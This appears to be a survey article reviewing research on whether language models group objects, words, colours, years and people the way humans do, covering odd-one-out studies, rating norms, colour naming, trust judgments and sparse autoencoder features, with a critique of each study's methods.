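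The colour result for GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret because people saw photographs and it did not. People could group a red mug with a red toy car, while GPT-3.5 had only the words *mug* and *toy car*. Du and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of the particular image would bring GPT-3.5 closer to people. Gemini provides a fairer test because it saw the photographs. It had dimensions for roundness and graininess that GPT-3.5 lacked, but still had none specific to red or black, which suggests that it did give colour less weight than people did.

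People also seem to take more into account for each object than the models do. For people, 7 to 13 dimensions per object were needed to predict nearly as much as the full set could, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

Du and colleagues tested whether familiar categories emerge from the dimensions, using 1,112 objects in 18 categories such as tools, furniture and musical instruments. They assigned each object to the category whose other members were nearest to it on average. This method put 87.1% of objects in the right category using the human dimensions, 83.4% using GPT-3.5's and 78.3% using Gemini's.

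This test is easier than clustering, so its much higher figures aren't directly comparable with the clustering AMI of about 0.55. Here the researchers supply the human categories and ask only where one missing object belongs, whereas k-means has to find the groups without labels. A model's space can place a new chair among known furniture even if nobody could have discovered the furniture category from the space alone.

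### Newer models and the same objects

GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini are long out of date. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4, but only on 2,171 triplets because of the cost, and still found notable differences from people.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader repeat with 77 open models and 128 of the THINGS objects. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "which of these two is most similar to this one?", built a 30-dimensional space from its answers, and rotated and scaled that space to fit the human one as closely as possible. They scored each model by the share of variation in the human space that its fitted space explained.

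Further training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a good score. Larger models also tended to do better (a correlation of 0.45 with the number of parameters), but size did not reliably improve the prediction once the analysis accounted for other characteristics. GPT-5.4, which Studdiford and colleagues included as a likely upper bound, scored below some open models that do much worse on standard tests of ability. FastText, an older program that gives each word one fixed embedding, also did notably well. These results give little reason to expect the most capable model to group objects in the most human way.

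The benefit of instruction training is harder to interpret. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that it brings a model's representations closer to people's, but they built the spaces from written answers. A model that has not learned to follow instructions may answer badly even if its embeddings contain the right similarities. Better answers would then raise the score even if the representations had not changed. Linhardt and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and embeddings in a small model, although theirs had already had instruction training.

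Disagreement was greater for animals and food than for furniture and containers, and greater for words with several meanings and for less typical members of a category. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used a different method, based on ten semantic dimensions, and also found the largest divergence in animacy, or how alive something seems. In that comparison, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were closer to people than GPT-3.5 was. Models have therefore plausibly moved closer to people since GPT-3.5, but they don't appear to do so steadily as they become more capable.

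### Concepts inferred from definitions

A word like *bat* has more than one meaning, so the word alone doesn't show which concept is meant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this problem by giving models a description and having them supply the word, as in a crossword. The prompt showed example descriptions with their words, then a new description. The researchers recorded the model's internal state just before it answered and used that as the model's representation of the concept.

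Their main model, Llama 3 70B, was trained only to predict the next word. It produced exactly the intended word for 79.5% of THINGS objects after one example and 89.5% after 24. The pattern of similarities among the concepts also stabilized with more examples. Its correlation with the pattern after 120 examples was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24, although the examples varied.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model was looking up memorised pairs. They put one false example in the prompt, pairing a description with a meaningless label, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it gave the right word more often. This makes it unlikely that the model was just copying from the prompt, though many of the definitions were surely in its training data.

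On the category test that Du and colleagues used, with a revised set of categories, the model's representations placed 90.6% of objects correctly, compared with 77.9% for FastText embeddings. They also predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText. Guessing gets 33.3%, and disagreement among people sets a ceiling of 67.7%, so the model covered a little over half the distance from chance to the ceiling. It was much less accurate about finer similarities than about broad categories.

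The model made its largest errors where people had relied on colour or texture. Some of these errors were unavoidable because people chose between photographs, while the model, like GPT-3.5, had only a definition.

The representations matched people's ratings closely when the question named a property. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as the speed of animals, and compared the order implied by the model's representations with people's ratings. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 exceeded 0.5. The correlation was weakest for the age of clothing. A model can therefore contain good information about speed or size even when its overall similarities weight those properties differently than people do.

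### Rating words one property at a time

Psychologists have long published norms, which are tables of average human ratings for thousands of words. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 words for how strongly they experience what the word refers to through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body.

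Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate the Glasgow words and the 4,442 words that appear in both sets. For each property, they compared how well the model agreed with an individual person to how well two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of properties on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well than a second person would.

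| Type of property | Number of properties | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.0 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory (pleasantness, concreteness and so on) | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions of the body | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decline from the top row to the bottom is clear, but matching a second person is a modest achievement because individual ratings are so noisy. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, a model that reproduced the crowd average would correlate at about 0.6 with each person's ratings, but a model that reached only 0.36 would still count as human-level in the table.

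The division between domains is less clear in the correlations with the averaged human ratings. GPT-4's ratings correlated with them at 0.93 for pleasantness and for concreteness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm, but only 0.64 for how exciting a word is. The low correlation for excitement probably reflects disagreement among people more than a weakness in GPT-4, because two separate sets of human norms for excitement correlate at just 0.62.

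Xu, Peng and colleagues also combined the properties in each domain and applied RSA. The two GPT models agreed with individual people only slightly less on sensory properties than on non-sensory ones, but far less on bodily actions. The two Google models agreed with people far less on both sensory properties and bodily actions than on non-sensory properties. A later check with DeepSeek-V3, a stronger open model, gave results similar to GPT-4's.

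### Does training on images help?

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had learned only from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues measured how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 for each property, and how closely people's ratings of that property followed their ratings of visual experience. The improvement was largest for the most visual properties. This relationship explained 70% of the variation in improvement for the GPT models and 26% for the Google models.

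This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained either. Studdiford and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from training on images, and even a small disadvantage after adjusting for other differences, though they tested few models trained on images. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models on the Glasgow and Lancaster norms and found that those trained on images were no better than the others at rating visual experience. Images may well help with some properties, but nobody has isolated the effect by training otherwise identical models with and without them.

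### What the wording of a question changes

Conde and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B rated the taste of *lemon* at 0.01 out of 5. People rate it at 4.45, and GPT-4o gave it 4.49.

Gemma's rating of zero may be a reasonable answer about itself rather than an error about lemons. Conde and colleagues kept the wording of the human study, "to what extent do you experience" the thing by tasting it, and a model has no tongue. When Xu, Peng and colleagues tried the original Lancaster instructions, ChatGPT consistently replied that it had no body, so they asked what "human beings experience" instead. Some of the poor agreement on the senses that Conde and colleagues found could therefore come from models answering about themselves. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since Xu, Peng and colleagues also found weaker agreement on the senses after changing the question.

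People and models may interpret a question differently even when the wording is identical, so it is sensible to try several wordings and see whether the result holds. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to using models to produce word ratings, also warns that many researchers don't report the exact prompt and settings. Companies can withdraw or replace a commercial model, after which nobody can repeat the test.

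### Whether models have seen the answers

The norms are public, so a model's training data may include them. A high correlation could then reflect memorized ratings.

Xu, Peng and colleagues compared the models' ratings with other sets of human ratings. GPT-4's correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.88 for pleasantness and from 0.93 to 0.87 for concreteness, but Gemini's correlation for excitement fell from 0.66 to 0.15. Since the results were generally similar, the researchers conclude that the models' abilities don't depend on a particular prompt. But similar results can't rule out memorisation, because the other ratings are also public and psychologists use them widely.

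Memorisation might explain part of the difference between domains. Psychologists have published several sets of ratings for pleasantness and concreteness, while Xu, Peng and colleagues could find no directly comparable alternative to the Lancaster ratings. A model has probably had more opportunities to read how pleasant *flower* is than how much people experience it through their torso. However, GPT-4 reached 0.88 on a separate set of ratings for how easily people can grasp things, which is evidence against a general inability to judge physical properties.

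The problem may grow as researchers use models to fill gaps in the norms, an approach that Trott (2024) examined in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* If later studies treat the models' ratings as human, they will partly measure how well one model agrees with another. The cleanest test uses new human ratings that could not have been in any model's training data.

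### Sarcasm, idioms and slang

Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) collected their own human ratings for *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*. They had 211 students rate sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence is sarcastic or whether it concerns the reader. The 240 sentences included plain statements, emotional ones, jokes, sarcasm, idioms and recent slang such as "This food is gas". Half were altered to remove the defining trait, so "bite the bullet" became "eat the bullet".

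Bollepally and colleagues compared people and models in two ways. To compare raw ratings, they averaged each of the 40 ratings across the sentences in a category, then correlated people's averages with the models'. To compare similarity structure, they applied representational similarity analysis (RSA) to the distances between individual sentences across the 40 ratings. In each pair of figures below, the first is for a basic prompt and the second is for a stricter one that required a number from 1 to 10 and a one-sentence reason.

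| Model | Raw ratings | Similarity structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.19 |

Raw ratings agreed better in every case except Llama 3.2 with the basic prompt. These ratings were new, so GPT-4's correlation of about 0.75 is some evidence that models can produce ratings fairly close to people's without having memorised them.

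Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers may come from different underlying representations. The drop from the first column to the second is weak evidence for this, because the similarity structure also comes from the models' ratings and the study did not examine internal states. The calculation for raw ratings also averages over groups of 20 sentences, which cancels errors about individual sentences. A model that generally rated sarcastic remarks as less sincere than plain ones would score well even if its ratings didn't identify the most sarcastic ones. RSA keeps the sentences separate, so it would reveal that failure, but it would also pick up more noise.

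The natural comparison is how well two groups of people agree on the similarity structure, but the paper gives this as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. Every model falls well short of the first range, though GPT-4 comes close to the second for some kinds of sentence. Models generally agreed with people best on plain and emotional sentences and less well on idioms and slang, which may be the more useful result for someone who wants a model to sort messages by tone.

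Larger and newer versions of Gemma did not improve consistently. Agreement on the structure of emotional sentences fell from 0.70 with Gemma 2 9B to 0.31 with Gemma 4 31B, but Gemma 4 did much better than Gemma 3 on slang (0.69 against 0.43). The stricter instructions lowered Llama 3.2's overall structure score from 0.49 to 0.19 and barely affected the other three models.

### Describing a category and relying on it

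A rating question names the property the model should consider, so good ratings don't show whether the model uses that property when nobody names it.

The first sign of this problem came from a much older model, a version of GPT-3. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* found that the model's concepts were less consistent across three psychological tasks than people's were, so a researcher who had run only one of the tasks could have been overconfident.

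Current models match people more closely when rating words than when responding freely to them. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words. When models rated the words on named properties, the best model's correlation with people was only about 0.1 below the level at which people agree with each other. When models responded freely and the researchers sorted the replies into kinds of property, no model correlated with people above 0.38, while agreement between people was over 0.9. Neither changing the prompt nor instruction training closed the gap.

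Listing associations is an unusual task, and a model that lists different properties than people do might still use the properties people list when it makes a decision. But the result does show that a model's ratings poorly predict what it will bring up unprompted.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues found human-like concepts in the states Llama formed while working out a word from its definition, but they caution that models "do not necessarily draw on these representations during typical text generation." So to learn which distinctions matter in a particular job, someone has to test the model on that job. For example, they could change a company's debt while keeping its product the same, then check whether the model moves the company to another group.

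## Colour, time, abstract words and people: domains that models divide differently

In the odd-one-out studies, models seemed to give colour less weight than people do. Researchers can compare category boundaries most directly for colour, because linguists have recorded what speakers of more than a hundred languages call the same few hundred colours. For time, abstract words and judgments about people, the evidence is mostly about which properties models rely on, and less about where their category boundaries are.

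### Naming colours

The standard test uses a grid of 330 colour chips from the World Color Survey, which collected colour names from speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies. If you label each chip with the name that speakers of a language most often give it, you get a map of that language's colour categories. Some languages divide the grid among a few words, while others, like English, use many more.

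A small colour vocabulary is simple but tells the listener little about which colour the speaker means. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used the information bottleneck to measure this trade-off and found that languages are nearly as accurate as their complexity allows. Languages differ mainly in how far they trade simplicity for accuracy.

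An example shows why neighbouring colours usually share a name. Suppose a language has two words for eight hues arranged in a circle, and people mention each hue equally often. One possible vocabulary gives each word four neighbouring hues, while another alternates the words around the circle. Both have a complexity of 1 bit. Because people's sense of a colour is imprecise, suppose also that a speaker's idea of a hue puts a probability of one half on that hue and a quarter on each neighbour. A word then conveys 0.59 bits about the colour in the first vocabulary but none in the second, where all eight hues are equally likely after either word.

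Imel and Zaslavsky gave 39 models the 330 chips one at a time and asked them to name each one, choosing from 14 English colour names, including peach, lavender and maroon. They described each chip with three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue that a screen would mix. Models that accept images also saw coloured squares. The researchers compared the resulting maps with one from American English speakers.

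No model reproduced the English map exactly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and the instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 27B came close. Many of the others had simpler systems than English, and many models without instruction training produced no coherent categories. Larger models generally did better. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, an earlier version of the study, describes the system of Llama 3.3 70B as efficient but less complex than English. Olmo 2 32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not match English but divided the grid somewhat like speakers of Mayoruna, a language of the western Amazon.

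Even the models that came close to English may have done so in a very different way from people. Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the test on the four best models with CIELAB coordinates, in which equal distances look about equally different to a human eye, and all four did much worse. Showing the larger models actual colours instead of numbers didn't help either. The models may have learned colour names largely from web pages that list screen codes beside them, which would make a familiar code more useful to them than a format closer to human vision.

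Instruction training seems to matter here too. Imel and Zaslavsky tested Olmo 2 32B at different points in its training. Its agreement with English rose only slightly during the first stage of up to 6 trillion tokens, then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage that included instruction data. As with the odd-one-out results, the training may have changed the model's categories or just made it better at answering the question.

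### Passing on invented colour words

A model could match English speakers by repeating what it has read, so Imel and Zaslavsky also used invented words. They followed an experiment that Xu, Dowman and Griffiths ran with people in 2013. The first learner sees some colours with random labels, such as *tovo* and *feglu*, and then labels all 330 chips. The next learner is taught a sample of those labels, and the process repeats for up to 13 generations. Each learner has to guess most of the labels, so the groupings that learners find natural gradually replace the random ones. Among people, the vocabularies came to resemble those of real languages.

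In the version for models, every learner was the same model with a new prompt containing six examples for each word in the vocabulary. The prompt described the colours only as "features". Imel and Zaslavsky ran this with Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. All four developed efficient vocabularies, mostly within about four generations. Gemini's vocabularies covered the range of complexity found in human languages, while the other three models ended up with simple ones. Four smaller models did much worse, and 19 of their 20 chains ended with one word covering all the colours.

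The result for Gemini is fairly strong. When the researchers shifted its finished maps along the hue axis, which keeps the shapes of the groups but moves their boundaries, the maps became less efficient and less like human languages. This test was inconclusive for the other three models. With 14 words, Gemini also matched human languages better than a simple program that gives each chip the label of the nearest example, while the other three models did worse than the program. But 14 words required 84 examples, and even Gemini only occasionally repeated 80% of the labels in its own prompt. The simple vocabularies in that condition may therefore reflect trouble using a long list of examples more than anything about colour.

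Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient categories that goes beyond copying their training data. This is plausible for Gemini, but a capable model might recognise the inputs as colours without being told, because three decimals between 0 and 1 are a common way to write a screen colour. To test something less familiar, the researchers showed Gemini 64 circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Its groups became more compact over the generations in the four chains they present, but they made no comparison with people.

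### Colours for words

In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) compared the colours that people and models associate with 100 words, such as *banana*, *ruby* and *danger*. They had 325 people pick from the 480 colours on a party game's board, and left out the answers of nine who reported colour blindness. Each word received at least 20 answers. For each of 162 CLIP-type models, they used the colour whose embedding was closest to the word's as the model's answer.

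The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it fell outside the region expected to contain 95% of human answers. People's own answers also failed fairly often when they compared each with everyone else's. The table shows average failure rates for people and for four of the six model families.

| Kind of word | People | Original CLIP design (94 models) | SigLIP (30) | MobileCLIP (10) | Multilingual (5) |
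|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Animals | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Plants | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Minerals | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Environment (sand, sky) | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Subjective (danger, hope) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Popular culture | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The table only partly supports Alabau-Bosque and colleagues' conclusion that models do well on concrete things and fail badly on abstract ones. Models of the original design did worse on the environment than on subjective words, and two model families failed less often than people on subjective words. The test is also more lenient where people disagree, because their answers then cover a larger region of the board.

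People and models differ more clearly on individual words. People most often chose red for *danger* and *rage*, green for *hope* and yellow for *happiness*. The models most often chose the same cell, I18, for all four. It was their most common choice for 11 of the 16 subjective words, though people chose it too for two of these, *peace* and *relax*. The models even chose it for *apple* and *toad*.

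Alabau-Bosque and colleagues call this a collapse into blue because the cell lies in the part of the board they labelled blue, but they also describe it as the greyest cell on the board. Grey would suggest that the models have no strong colour association for *danger*, rather than the wrong one. The researchers also tested the models on meaningless inputs, such as random strings. According to their table, 45 models defaulted to the grey cell, 44 defaulted to a particular colour and 73 had no consistent default (the paper's text gives different percentages). A model that defaults to blue would get *winter* right even if it had no colour association for winter.

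The human answers aren't universal either. Most participants were young Spanish speakers, who chose yellow for *tractor*, probably because of a popular Spanish song about a yellow tractor. The study also left out chatbots, which would presumably say that danger is red if asked.

### Distances between years

According to the Weber–Fechner law, the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing. An extra kilogram is easier to notice in a light bag than in a heavy one. If something similar holds for time, ten years should seem longer near the present than in the distant past.

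Li, Yao and colleagues, in *The Other Mind* (2026), asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, which came to a million ratings per model. They then checked which of three formulas predicted the ratings best. One used the logarithms of the years as ordinary numbers, and another counted how many digits have to change to turn one year into the other. The third measured each year from a reference year *R*. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of *R*, the distance is

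d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

and for years on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added instead of subtracted.

If *R* is 2025, the years 2015 and 2005 are 10 and 20 years back, so the distance between them is log 2, or 0.69. The years 1825 and 1625 are 200 and 400 years back, so the distance between them is the same. The distance between 1825 and 1815 is only 0.05, though they are also ten years apart.

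The third formula fit most of the models best, and the pattern was clearest in the larger ones. When the prompt called the same items numbers instead of years, the first formula fit most models best. So the models compare identical digits differently depending on whether they stand for dates, and they seem to treat recent dates specially.

The year the models treat as the present is less clear. Li and colleagues fixed *R* at 2025 because letting it vary generally gave uninterpretable results. They also looked for the stretch of years in which neighbouring years seemed least alike, which gave 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen 2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. They warn that other influences affect these estimates.

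Strangely, the formula also puts 2015 farther from 2035 (a distance of 4.6) than from 1525 (3.9). A model that followed it exactly would separate past from future very sharply. The formula fits the models better than the alternatives do, but not exactly, so the models may separate the two less sharply or not at all. They did tend to rate future years as more alike than past years, perhaps because text contains much less about what distinguishes 2300 from 2310.

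Li and colleagues suggest that some of this structure comes from the training text, because separate embedding models, which turn text into points without answering questions, also space the years unevenly. In certain layers of the ten open models, between 0.67% and 1.71% of the units responded much more strongly to years than to the same digits presented as numbers. In the larger models, the average activity of these units was lowest near the reference year and rose for years further from it in either direction.

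The study compares models with a general law of perception rather than with people's ratings of the same years, so it doesn't measure how much models and people differ. One likely difference is that a person's sense of the present moves forward every day, while a model's probably stays near the dates in its training data unless the prompt supplies a newer one.

### What abstract words bring to mind

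The difference Chlapanis and colleagues found between rating words and responding freely to them also has a direction. They asked models for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. For *art*, these might be a painting, a feeling of awe or creativity. They then sorted the replies into four kinds and measured whether a model gave each kind of reply for the same words as people did.

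GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave many more word associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and other inner states. They gave about as many sensory and social replies as people, but often for different words. The table shows the models' correlations with people on this task and on a separate one, in which the models rated words on named properties.

| | Average of the four kinds | Senses and movement | Inner states | Social | Word associations | Rating task |
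|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Two groups of people (estimate) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

The last row compares the averages of two groups, and a single person who gave four answers per word would surely score well below 0.97. But random variation in the models' answers explains little of the gap, because running Gemma 3 4B a hundred times instead of ten raised its correlation only from 0.31 to 0.32.

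The AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sorted the replies. This also makes little difference, because using human labels instead changed the average correlation by only about 0.01. Translation is harder to rule out, because the human replies came from a German study and the models worked with English versions of the words.

A second experiment, based on a different human study, gave similar results. The best model reached 0.37 on abstract words, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. For concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, still far below the human figure. The models seem to list different properties from people for both kinds of word, with a larger difference for abstract ones, although Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

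On the abstract words, the models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that similarities in the models' training text and later training may partly explain this. They found that versions without instruction training were moderately closer to people, the opposite of the pattern for colour names and odd-one-out choices. However, these versions could do the task only with examples in the prompt, which may have influenced their answers.

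### Judging whether to trust someone

Psychologists often divide trustworthiness into competence, goodwill towards others and integrity. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, tested whether models combine these traits as people do. They wrote descriptions of a senior manager, a friend who wants a business loan, a friend starting a charity, a trip guide and a babysitter. Each description made the person high or low on each trait and gave a gender, an age and a religion, for 144 versions per scenario. Five models responded to every version 12 times, giving 43,200 runs. About a thousand people each read a single description.

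Models and people first made a decision, such as how much to lend, and then filled in a questionnaire that scored the three traits. Both gave higher scores to people who were described favourably, but the models' scores were more extreme. On a five-point scale, the average model scored managers described as competent 3.58 points higher than those described as incompetent, while people scored them 1.57 points higher.

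The descriptions varied the three traits independently, so scores from a reader who took each statement at face value would barely correlate. But people's scores correlated strongly, especially for goodwill and integrity. The table shows the correlation between those two. Lerman and Dover used different versions of the Gemini models in different scenarios.

| Scenario | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
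|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Loan | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Charity | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Trip guide | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Babysitter | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) compares the models' scores to separate columns in a spreadsheet. The comparison fits the two Gemini models in the manager scenario, but in every other case the models also linked goodwill with integrity to some extent.

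People's way of judging is not necessarily worse. If kind people are usually more honest, it is reasonable to infer one trait from the other. But part of the difference may come from the study's design. Each human score came from a different person, and some people give high marks on every question, which makes the traits look correlated. Repeated runs of one model vary much less in how generously they score. Lerman and Dover acknowledge this mismatch. It probably also helps explain why the models' decisions were more predictable. The three traits and the personal details together explained 84% of the variation in the babysitting hours GPT-5 allowed, compared with 21% for people.

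The models also weighted the traits differently from one another. In the loan scenario, GPT-5 lent about $16,500 more for each extra point of competence and about $9,900 more for each point of integrity. Gemini 1.5 Pro lent about $10,800 and $14,000 more, respectively. Suppose one applicant scores 4 on competence and 2 on integrity, another scores 2 and 4, and they are otherwise identical. By these estimates, GPT-5 would lend the first applicant about $13,200 more, while Gemini would lend the second about $6,200 more.

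All five models lent $10,800 to $34,700 more to a 60-year-old than to an otherwise identical 20-year-old. GPT-5 also lent about $6,200 less to Muslims than to Christians, while three of the other models showed no significant difference. Neither age nor religion significantly affected how much people lent, and Lerman and Dover conclude that the models are more biased than people. But only 201 people answered the loan questions, and their answers varied widely, so the study could easily have missed a bias of several thousand dollars. In the manager scenario, personal details had little or no effect on most of the models' ratings.

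### Boundaries, weights and newer models

Colour naming is the only case here in which models and people clearly draw the boundaries of the same categories in different places. The boundary between past and future might be another, but we would need human ratings to establish that. For abstract words and trust, models recognise the same properties as people but differ in how much they use them or how closely they link them. The grey answers for *danger* and *hope* look more like missing associations than shifted boundaries.

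Differences in weight can still produce different boundaries when a decision is yes-or-no. If a lender set a minimum loan estimate for approval, GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept different applicants even if both models gave each applicant the same ratings for competence and integrity.

The gap in colour naming has probably shrunk, because the larger instruction-trained models came closest to English. However, the newest models in that study date from early 2025. In the study of years, the larger models also followed the human-like pattern more clearly.

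The gap for abstract words has not shrunk in the same way. In the first experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an average correlation of 0.35 with people, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 0.22. Gemini 3 Flash also scored below Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both newer models again scored below their older counterparts in the second experiment. Among the Gemma 3 models, the largest scored lowest in the first experiment, but larger models generally did better on the rating task.

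In the trust study, GPT-5 linked goodwill and integrity less closely than GPT-4o mini did in all five scenarios, so it matched people less well. GPT-4o mini is small as well as older, so the difference may have more to do with size than with age.

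## Looking for categories in a model's internal features

An embedding mixes everything a model represents about a word into one list of numbers, so two words can be close because of their meaning, grammar or spelling. A model might contain fairly human categories that don't show up in the overall distances between words. To find them, researchers try to separate the list into individual properties, or features, and compare words by those. Comparing words this way has mostly not brought the models' categories closer to people's. The main exception is a study that used a different method and probably an easier test.

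### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers, and it outputs one number. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so we can't simply read the model's categories from its neurons, as we could if one responded only to birds and another only to tools.

The usual explanation is that models represent far more properties than they have dimensions. Gemma 3 270M, for example, represents each token with 640 numbers at each layer. A 640-dimensional space can hold at most 640 directions at right angles to each other, so the directions for thousands of properties have to overlap a little.

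Suppose a model uses two neurons to represent three properties, and their outputs are (1, 0) for a word that names a bird, (−0.5, 0.87) for a tool and (−0.5, −0.87) for a colour. If the first neuron outputs −0.5, the word could name a tool or a colour. The two outputs together identify the property if only one property is present at a time.

### Rewriting a state as a few features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It has two steps, which Bolik and colleagues write as

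F(x) = τ(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d F(x) + b_d

The first line, the encoder, scores how well an internal state x matches each of thousands of patterns, which are the rows of the matrix Wₑ. The *b* terms shift the scores, and τ sets negative scores to zero (in some designs, all scores below a threshold). The features with nonzero scores are active. The second line, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's score, to get x̂, an approximation of x.

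Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping few features active. Researchers name the features afterwards, as they do with the dimensions in odd-one-out studies. They choose each name by looking at the texts that activate the feature most.

In the example with two neurons, the rows of Wₑ could be the three directions. The state (1, 0) scores 1 for bird and −0.5 for both tool and colour, so only bird is active and the decoder returns (1, 0). If bird and tool are both present, the state is the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87). Bird and tool each score only 0.5 because their directions partly cancel, so an SAE with a threshold of 0.6 would miss both.

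### Comparing words by shared features

Once each word has a set of active features, the similarity of two words can be the share of features they have in common, known as the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = (features active for both) / (features active for at least one)

Suppose *robin* activates the features animal, bird, wings, song and garden, *penguin* activates animal, bird, wings, swimming and ice, and *trout* activates animal, swimming, river and food. *Robin* and *penguin* share three of the seven features they activate between them, a similarity of 0.43. *Penguin* and *trout* share two of seven, or 0.29, so this measure groups *penguin* with *robin*. It counts every active feature equally, regardless of how strongly it is active or how much it matters to being a bird.

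Bolik and colleagues applied this measure to the category and typicality data that Shani and colleagues had digitised. Individual SAE features often make sense to people, so sets of them might match human categories better than the raw internal states do. The table shows the highest AMI at any layer. Most models had several SAEs, which differ in how many features they have and how many are active at once.

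| Model | Raw states | Feature overlap (lowest to highest SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 (both) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 (both) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 (one SAE) |

Only four of the 35 SAEs did better than the raw states, all of them on the three larger Gemma models. The others may have done worse partly because they describe a word with too few features. For all ten combinations of Gemma model and dictionary size, the SAE with the most active features (about 60 to 150 per token) had a higher AMI than the one with the fewest (about 10 to 20).

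Feature overlap was no better at predicting typicality. Bolik and colleagues ranked the members of each category by their overlap with the category's name, and these rankings' correlations with human ratings were scattered around zero in every model. The rankings did correlate with those from the model's own cosine similarities at the same layer. This is partly expected, because the SAE is trained to reconstruct the state from which those cosines are computed.

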